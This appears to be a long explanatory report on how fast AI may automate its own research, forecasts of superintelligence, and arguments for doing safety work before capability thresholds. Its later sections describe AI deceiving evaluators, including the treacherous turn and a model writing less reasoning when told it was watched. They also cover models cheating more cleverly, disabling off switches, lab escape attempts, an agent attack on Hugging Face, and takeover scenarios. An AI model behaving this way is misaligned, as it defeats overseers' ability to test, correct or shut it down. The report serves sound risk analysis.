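Whether the simple model accelerates depends on the ratio a/b, which researchers can estimate from past data. When software (S) grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort (R) exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, so a/b equals the growth rate of S divided by that of R. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, including 1.5-fold for small training runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

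Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on the estimates used for growth in efficiency and research effort. If efficiency triples each year and research effort grows 2.5-fold, dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives 1.2, so progress would accelerate. If effort instead grows as fast as the stock of chips, the ratio is 0.92 and progress would slow down. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the ratio is about 2 or more on either measure of effort.

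Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Their central estimate of the ratio was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought such AI had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

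The two 2026 papers don't start from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. Each further point requires more efficient algorithms, which take more research to find, and a 15% gain would cover the extra work. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it four times as productive. By that estimate, the feedback is about 60% as strong as it needs to be (9 divided by 15).

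Tadepalli's paper estimates a return for each of the two kinds of progress that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI development requires. The smaller return determines whether the acceleration sustains itself, which it did in 49% of the paper's simulations.

| Estimate | Research that AI does | Strength of feedback (above 1 is self-sustaining) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Its share since coding agents appeared | About 0.6 | Not calculated |
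| *Efficiency vs Capability*: cheaper AI labour | A growing share | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability*: more tasks AI can do | A growing share | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Davidson and Houlden | All of it | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The estimates could all be right, because the 0.6 describes AI that helps with part of the work, while the others concern what happens as AI takes over more of it. In that case, the present acceleration would not sustain itself, but a later one would. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the gain per point has been rising, so their average may understate the current gain. However, they based that average on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the kind of evidence that proved misleading in METR's trial. The 49% figure may also be too high, because Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on compute for experiments.

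### Measurements that would decide the question

The most useful missing figure is how quickly algorithmic efficiency is rising inside the leading companies. This rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its plausible range, but 85% do when it is in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ tenfold, partly because companies stopped disclosing how much compute their models use.

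Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. No public data exist on spending on AI agents for research. With these figures for several generations of models, researchers could calculate how much each generation raises research productivity without relying on staff's own reports.

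Companies already have much of this information. Anthropic showed METR its history of algorithmic efficiency, its staff numbers and its spending on AI agents over time, though METR could publish little of it. McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap applies most clearly to the methods behind the gains. Publishing only a yearly growth rate would reveal less, but it could still help competitors decide where to invest. In November, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace.

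A more direct test would come from a company whose research compute and staff stopped growing, whether because of regulation or a chip shortage. If its models still kept improving faster and faster, AI would be driving the acceleration.

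## When superintelligence is expected, and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasts of when machines will outdo people at everything range from 2027 to the end of the century. Some forecasters have moved their dates about a year earlier because METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Other dates come from a survey that is two years old. Most forecasters have expected AI to pass difficult tests later than it did, but people who predicted superintelligence by a particular year have so far been too early.

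### Which event the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates when AI will reach several milestones on the way to superintelligence. AI counts as an automated coder once the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a superhuman AI researcher once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is slightly below superintelligence, which far surpasses the best humans, but many people call both superintelligence.

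Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Because that includes physical work, superintelligence could arrive well before high-level machine intelligence does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, uses the term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The date that matters most for human control is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this point in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

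### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast when AI will cross a threshold is to pick a measure, set the threshold value, and extend the trend until it reaches that value. METR's May 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. If it doubles every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks in 24 months, in spring 2028. If it doubles every four months, that would take about 13.5 months, until summer 2027.

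So far the faster trend fits better. It predicts a horizon of about 45 hours by November 2026, compared with 29 hours on the slower trend, and METR's November update suggests about 40. But the starting point is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for METR's May measurement runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach a horizon of one working month about six months after that measurement if the true value was 55 hours, and 17 months after it if the true value was 8.5.

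A model with a one-month horizon would still fail at half of all month-long software tasks, so it would not be superintelligent. If its 80% horizon were a quarter of its 50% horizon, as METR's formula implies when β is 1, the model would need two more doublings to complete 80% of month-long tasks. Even that might not be enough to automate AI research. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), full automation would be unlikely to follow quickly.

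The date also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results and two or three times shorter on a random selection of the work inside AI companies. Even if time horizons double every four months, AI could therefore reach a one-month horizon on the easily checked tasks about two years before it does on ordinary company work.

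### Modelling the automation of research

A simple trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which the AI Futures Project includes in its model. The model originally used time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive, but nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project has since August 2026 given most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

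A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, so that AI which gives no help counts as zero. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value for August, gives spring 2030.

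Time horizons and company revenue gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the uncertain inputs to all three methods by judgment. The project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

The forecasts changed sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably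 arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate assumes that the estimate is right and the model is basically sound. But when something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong. Lifland and his colleagues investigated why their model had not predicted the acceleration and reached no firm conclusion.

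Tadepalli (2026) makes a different objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR's report is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but people who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt that it would quickly follow. They think AI would still need data from other fields, which takes time to collect, and the report has no evidence on this point. Even Mowshowitz, who shares much of the AI Futures Project's alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

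Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much such dates can move. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. At the start of 2026 he expected the automated coder in late 2029, but by April he expected it in mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, an even chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

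### Asking researchers and forecasters

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026.

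The answers depend heavily on the wording. When the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better than people could also do every job. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Only about 10% of the researchers invited took part, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

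On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020 and had moved to 2032 by April 2026, according to O'Neill and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, platforms and models all show it. However, people using these methods see many of the same benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

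*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks about events that will happen or not soon enough that their forecasts can be checked. The institute also asks the public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

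Company heads tend to give earlier dates. In January 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls a similar prediction by Anthropic unlikely to come true. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but says the company may miss it, according to the news site The Gentle Light.

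| Forecaster | Event | Date | Forecast made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Metaculus | First "general AI system" | 2032 (median) | April 2026 | O'Neill and colleagues |
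| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 (50% chance) | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 (50% chance) | December 2024 | Portfolio |

### Benchmarks and mathematics

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU.

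More recent forecasts have also underestimated progress. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast was too low even though he had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less.

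But some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Participants in a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81%.

The largest known forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics problems. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem,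 in September 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). AI reached this milestone 28 years before the researchers' median date.

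An error this large is a reason to distrust the same researchers' 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence, but mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because computers can check proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, disagrees, saying people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

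The proof is also weaker evidence of superintelligence than it first appears. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond the mathematics he had mastered. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If that draft is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI. However, people have solved hundreds of other open problems with AI since September, and the draft would not show that those problems could be solved without it.

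### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it gives numbers and dates. In early 2026, its authors compared each numerical prediction with actual progress and put the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. The scenario places the transition from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and finish in mid-2029.

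By August the authors estimated the pace at 70–90%. In November, after METR's report, they concluded that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

These grades depend on how the authors combine the predictions. For 2025, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The authors preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. The low grade for AI's effect on research speed mostly reflects a correction to their estimate of where AI stood in early 2025. Some political predictions failed. The scenario had China bringing its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, which apparently has not happened.

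### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

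Forecasts for the wider economy have done better. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Predictions that AI would quickly change how people work have tended to be too early. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger, a small tracker of prominent predictions, counts both as misses. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

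### Missed deadlines and warnings of catastrophe

Predictions of superintelligence have repeatedly failed over the decades. The statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thought it more likely than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Hinton, who now warns that there is a year left to act, said in 2016 that AI would outdo radiologists within five years.

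Some well-known deadlines were requests for action rather than forecasts. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on. The letter did not predict a disaster within six months, so the lack of one does not prove it wrong.

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Two months later, the company gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and say companies are not on track to align one.

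In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this an outlier, since even most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. If neither happens by May 2027, that will not show he was wrong, because he said only that there was a reasonable chance.

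Warnings of AI catastrophe by a particular date have so far been wrong, but this is weak evidence about whether a catastrophe will eventually happen. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power at 10%. Years without a disaster are compatible with that estimate and with much lower ones.

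## Why safety work might have to come before a capability threshold

A forecast date for superintelligence is a deadline for safety work only if work done after that date would be too late. With most technologies, late safety work is still worth doing. Car makers fitted seat belts decades after the first fatal crashes, and the belts have saved lives ever since. People who think AI is different argue that a capable enough system could prevent people from correcting it, so the safeguards must already work when it appears. The argument is convincing for some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, and weaker for others. It also depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will hold for much stronger ones, which nobody has measured.

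### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument, based on speed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Similarly, people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. Wiener concluded that if nobody can interrupt the machine in time, its users had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. The argument applies to any machine that acts quickly and irrevocably, even if it is no cleverer than people.

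In 1965, I. J. Good thought a machine that could design better machines would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Is This the Singularity?*). Some safety work therefore has to come first, since nobody could trust the advice of a machine that wasn't docile, but Good leaves the rest to the machine. Many safety researchers now hope for something similar, an AI just trustworthy enough to work out how to align its successors. If they can build one, they will have to solve much less of the problem in advance.

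In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why people might not notice that an AI wasn't docile. An AI with goals of its own would have reason to behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise change it or shut it down. It would turn against them only once it was strong enough to win. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, an AI's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger.

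The same gap is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that researchers do all their experiments on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail on the stronger AI, nobody will be left to try again.

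In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) uses engineering failures to illustrate the problem. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix it on Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The engineers had planned for mistakes, but this one destroyed their means of correcting them. A superintelligence that disabled its own off switch would leave its developers in the same position.

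### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, for example, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

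Collingridge's dilemma supports only part of the case for doing safety work first. Removing lead from petrol took a century, but it was possible. And if people can't foresee a technology's harms, they may spend years preparing for the wrong ones. Collingridge himself advised keeping decisions reversible instead of trying to predict everything. For AI, that means preserving people's ability to correct and shut down systems, which developers can work on without knowing exactly what will go wrong.

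### Christiano's lectures and Irving's essay

Paul Christiano, whose six-month warning made news in November, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. The text that Christiano and Wiblin published describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with a person no more able to stop them than to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover is roughly even if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes the true chance is much lower because they won't go that fast, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic government action. He didn't derive these estimates from a quantitative model, and he says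 any number is a subjective opinion.

Christiano's short-term risk estimates seem to have risen. In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%. He also gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Multiplying that by his 50% estimate gives one in six, which roughly fits his remark that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

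Christiano wants to slow down now partly because slowing down later will take preparation. If a company stops work on a dangerous model but can't keep it secure, a rival may steal it and carry on. The company would then be in a close race with a less careful competitor, which would make it much harder to stop again. The ability to stop safely takes time to build, so work on it has to start before it is needed.

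Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a higher figure over a longer period. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a *Time* essay published on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The figure mostly reflects how little he knows. The Ukrainian news site Glavred quotes him as saying that he used to give a range of 10% to 90%, and then decided the honest thing was to take the middle.

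Irving wants to pause AI development now because he expects the basic disputes about AI safety to stay unsettled until it is too late to change course. But a pause would only postpone the danger unless research could settle some of these disputes before superintelligence exists. Irving evidently thinks research can help, since he has co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, to pursue several neglected approaches to alignment (Reed, 2026).

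### Conditions for the argument

Safety work must come before a threshold if three things are true:

1. People cannot undo a failure that happens past the threshold.
2. They cannot add the missing safeguard quickly once they see the need for it.
3. What they learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

The last condition has to be partly but not completely true. If nothing carries over from weak models to strong ones, early safety research is useless, and the only protection is not to build the strong ones. MIRI's position is close to this. Bensinger and colleagues see not building superintelligence at all as the main way to avoid catastrophe. If everything carries over, developers can test a safeguard on weak models until it works, and it hardly matters that they get only one try on the strong model.

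The slogan "only one try" also combines two separate problems, having a deadline and having only one chance to succeed. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the difference with an asteroid. If astronomers see the asteroid coming years ahead, people may be able to send one mission to deflect it, watch what happens and send another, so they have several tries before the deadline. If they instead rely on a shield close to Earth, they can't see whether it works until the asteroid arrives, so they have one try however early they finish the shield. Starting AI safety work sooner helps with the deadline, but it helps with the single try only if it makes the safeguard more reliable.

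Suppose a safeguard that passes every test on weaker models has a 70% chance of working on the first AI able to take over. With three independent tries, people would have a 97% chance of at least one success, compared with 70% for a single try. They might also have to develop new safeguards repeatedly, as each generation of AI finds ways around the old ones. Even with a 95% chance of success each time, they would have only a 60% chance of getting through ten generations.

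### Recovering from a failure

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines the critical point as the moment when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, whether one system could do so alone or many would have to act together. A failure past that point would be permanent almost by definition, because the people who might correct it would be dead or disempowered. The main dispute is whether AI will ever reach that point.

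Christiano thinks that if a far more capable model started to escape its developer's control, the situation could escalate until people could no longer stop it. Mowshowitz agrees, but suspects that many people don't, and lists several milder endings that would leave people able to try again: the AI might get the high score it was trained to seek and stop seeking further control, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice in time.

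Some failures would be permanent even if AI never took over. Nobody can undo the theft of a model's parameters, because the thief can make more copies. Security is therefore the clearest example of a safeguard that has to be in place before the capability threshold.

### Adding safeguards afterwards

Even a recoverable failure is dangerous if the remedy takes too long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, imagines a century of technological progress squeezed into ten years. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The paper argues that human thinking and institutional timetables would hardly speed up, so governments would struggle to learn from one crisis before the next.

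AI could shorten the lead time by designing safeguards, as Good suggested. But Christiano expects that people will soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check AI. They would then need a checker they could trust before they could use AI's help. Other safeguards are easier to add late. A company can restrict what a model may do, or a government can suspend its use, as long as the model can't prevent them.

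### Whether lessons carry over

RLHF offers evidence both for and against the idea that safety methods developed on weaker models will work on stronger ones. Christiano and others developed it on models far weaker than today's, and it still worked several generations later, when it helped make ChatGPT possible. But Christiano now calls it extremely difficult to scale and expects it to break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

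Irving told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by comparing AI to a person trusted with money. Lending someone ten dollars won't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a sensible thief would return the ten.

AI models can already tell some tests from real use. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that evaluators found OpenAI's Astra model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. These findings make the model's good behaviour in tests less informative, though they don't show that it was hiding bad intentions.

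Carlsmith replies that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, and gives the example of the moon landing, for which engineers first worked on lower-stakes problems that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. However, an AI system, unlike a rocket, may behave differently when it can detect that it is being observed, so lower-stakes work may teach engineers less about it.

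The dispute is partly about what each side has claimed. Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of sometimes implying that experiments teach nothing before the critical try. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he has always asked whether people will learn *enough*. Put that way, the disagreement is about a quantity, and neither side has an estimate of it. A useful test would be to develop a safeguard on one generation of models, leave it unchanged, and record how well it works on each later one. (The next part of the story, how quickly such methods are improving, is a separate matter.)

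### Several thresholds

People who say that safety must come first have at least four different events in mind, and these could happen years apart.

Some define the threshold as AI able to resist correction. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating many agents. He says companies already train for abilities very close to these. An AI could have all four and still be worse than people at many other things, so AI might reach this threshold before superintelligence. In a passage quoted by CBS News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees that AI needn't surpass people at everything to be very dangerous.

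For others, the threshold is AI that automates AI research. This might harm nobody directly, but it would bring the other thresholds closer. According to Mint, Christiano said in September that OpenAI had predicted AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months, while his own estimate ranged from several months to several years. A statement reproduced by Clark warns that automated research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and says society may need "the option to buy time". Safeguards for this threshold are ways to measure and slow the acceleration, and they have to be ready before it becomes too fast for institutions to follow.

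A third group worries about dangerous AI abilities that anyone can use, such as help with designing a biological weapon. The public usually gets an ability later than the company that develops it, which gives people time to prepare. They can also protect themselves without changing the AI, by fixing insecure software or stockpiling vaccines. Governments might still be able to learn from a terrible attack.

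The last threshold is the point at which a few people's hold on power becomes permanent. Even perfectly obedient AI could help them reach it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before that point. Rivals are more likely to agree while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

| Threshold | Safeguard needed beforehand | What may be impossible to undo |
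|---|---|---|
| AI can resist correction | Reliable alignment and shutdown | Loss of human control |
| AI automates AI research | Ways to measure and slow progress | Lost time on every other safeguard |
| Anyone can use dangerous abilities | Access limits, secure software, medical defences | Deaths, and the spread of copied models |
| Power becomes entrenched | Power-sharing agreements and independent oversight | Rule by a small group |

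A safeguard for one threshold can bring another closer. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor at Harvard, is less worried about rogue AI than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful systems. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he supports a pause but also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals. If alignment makes AI obey its owners, and those owners are the danger, solving alignment first makes things worse. Casper's objection doesn't apply to safeguards such as independent audits, which restrain both the AI and its owners.

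### Gradual progress and warnings

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how fast AI would arrive in 2008, in exchanges collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected many organizations to improve AI step by step, while Yudkowsky thought one system might improve itself suddenly. Bostrom later distinguished a fast transition to superintelligence, lasting minutes to days, from a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades. In a fast transition, only safeguards that already exist can help.

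Progress so far has been rapid but not sudden on this scale, which favours those who expect warnings. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Sam Marks argues that AI may try to deceive people before it is good at it, so developers could catch it and improve their methods. How good safeguards must be also depends on the speed of progress. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* reports an exchange in which Tamlyn Hunt argued that only perfect solutions would do, because AI would become superintelligent almost overnight. The alignment researcher Jan Leike replied that there is only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the standard depends on how the technology develops.

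Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can still be too fast. German troops entered France in 1940 one battalion after another, but the French had no time to study the first battalion and rebuild their fortifications before the next arrived.

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, a warning two doublings before a threshold would give developers about seven months to respond. Two years' notice would require a warning nearly seven doublings ahead, when models could handle tasks only about a hundredth as long as those at the threshold. For a threshold at tasks that take a person a year of work, the warning would have to come from models that can handle tasks of about 20 hours, a level the best models seem to have passed in 2026.

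Both sides cite the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One side sees it as a failure that people survived and can learn from, and the other as a small version of a future takeover. Soares sees earlier misbehaviour as a similar warning. He told Clearer Thinking that an AI's escape attempt in a laboratory can seem "kind of cute", but that the same drives would be lethal in something much smarter. Training can also remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Christiano says that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

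People may also ignore a warning. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay adds that at least two Soviet engineers worked out in advance how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive, so they told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control room didn't display the number operators needed for this. AI companies have done better at least once. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But the company later released the model even though outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

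### Control through deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, reject the assumption that more intelligence means less human control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They would therefore keep control by limiting permissions, monitoring and auditing systems, adding fail-safes, and trusting a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. Much of this can wait until a model exists and people know how they want to use it.

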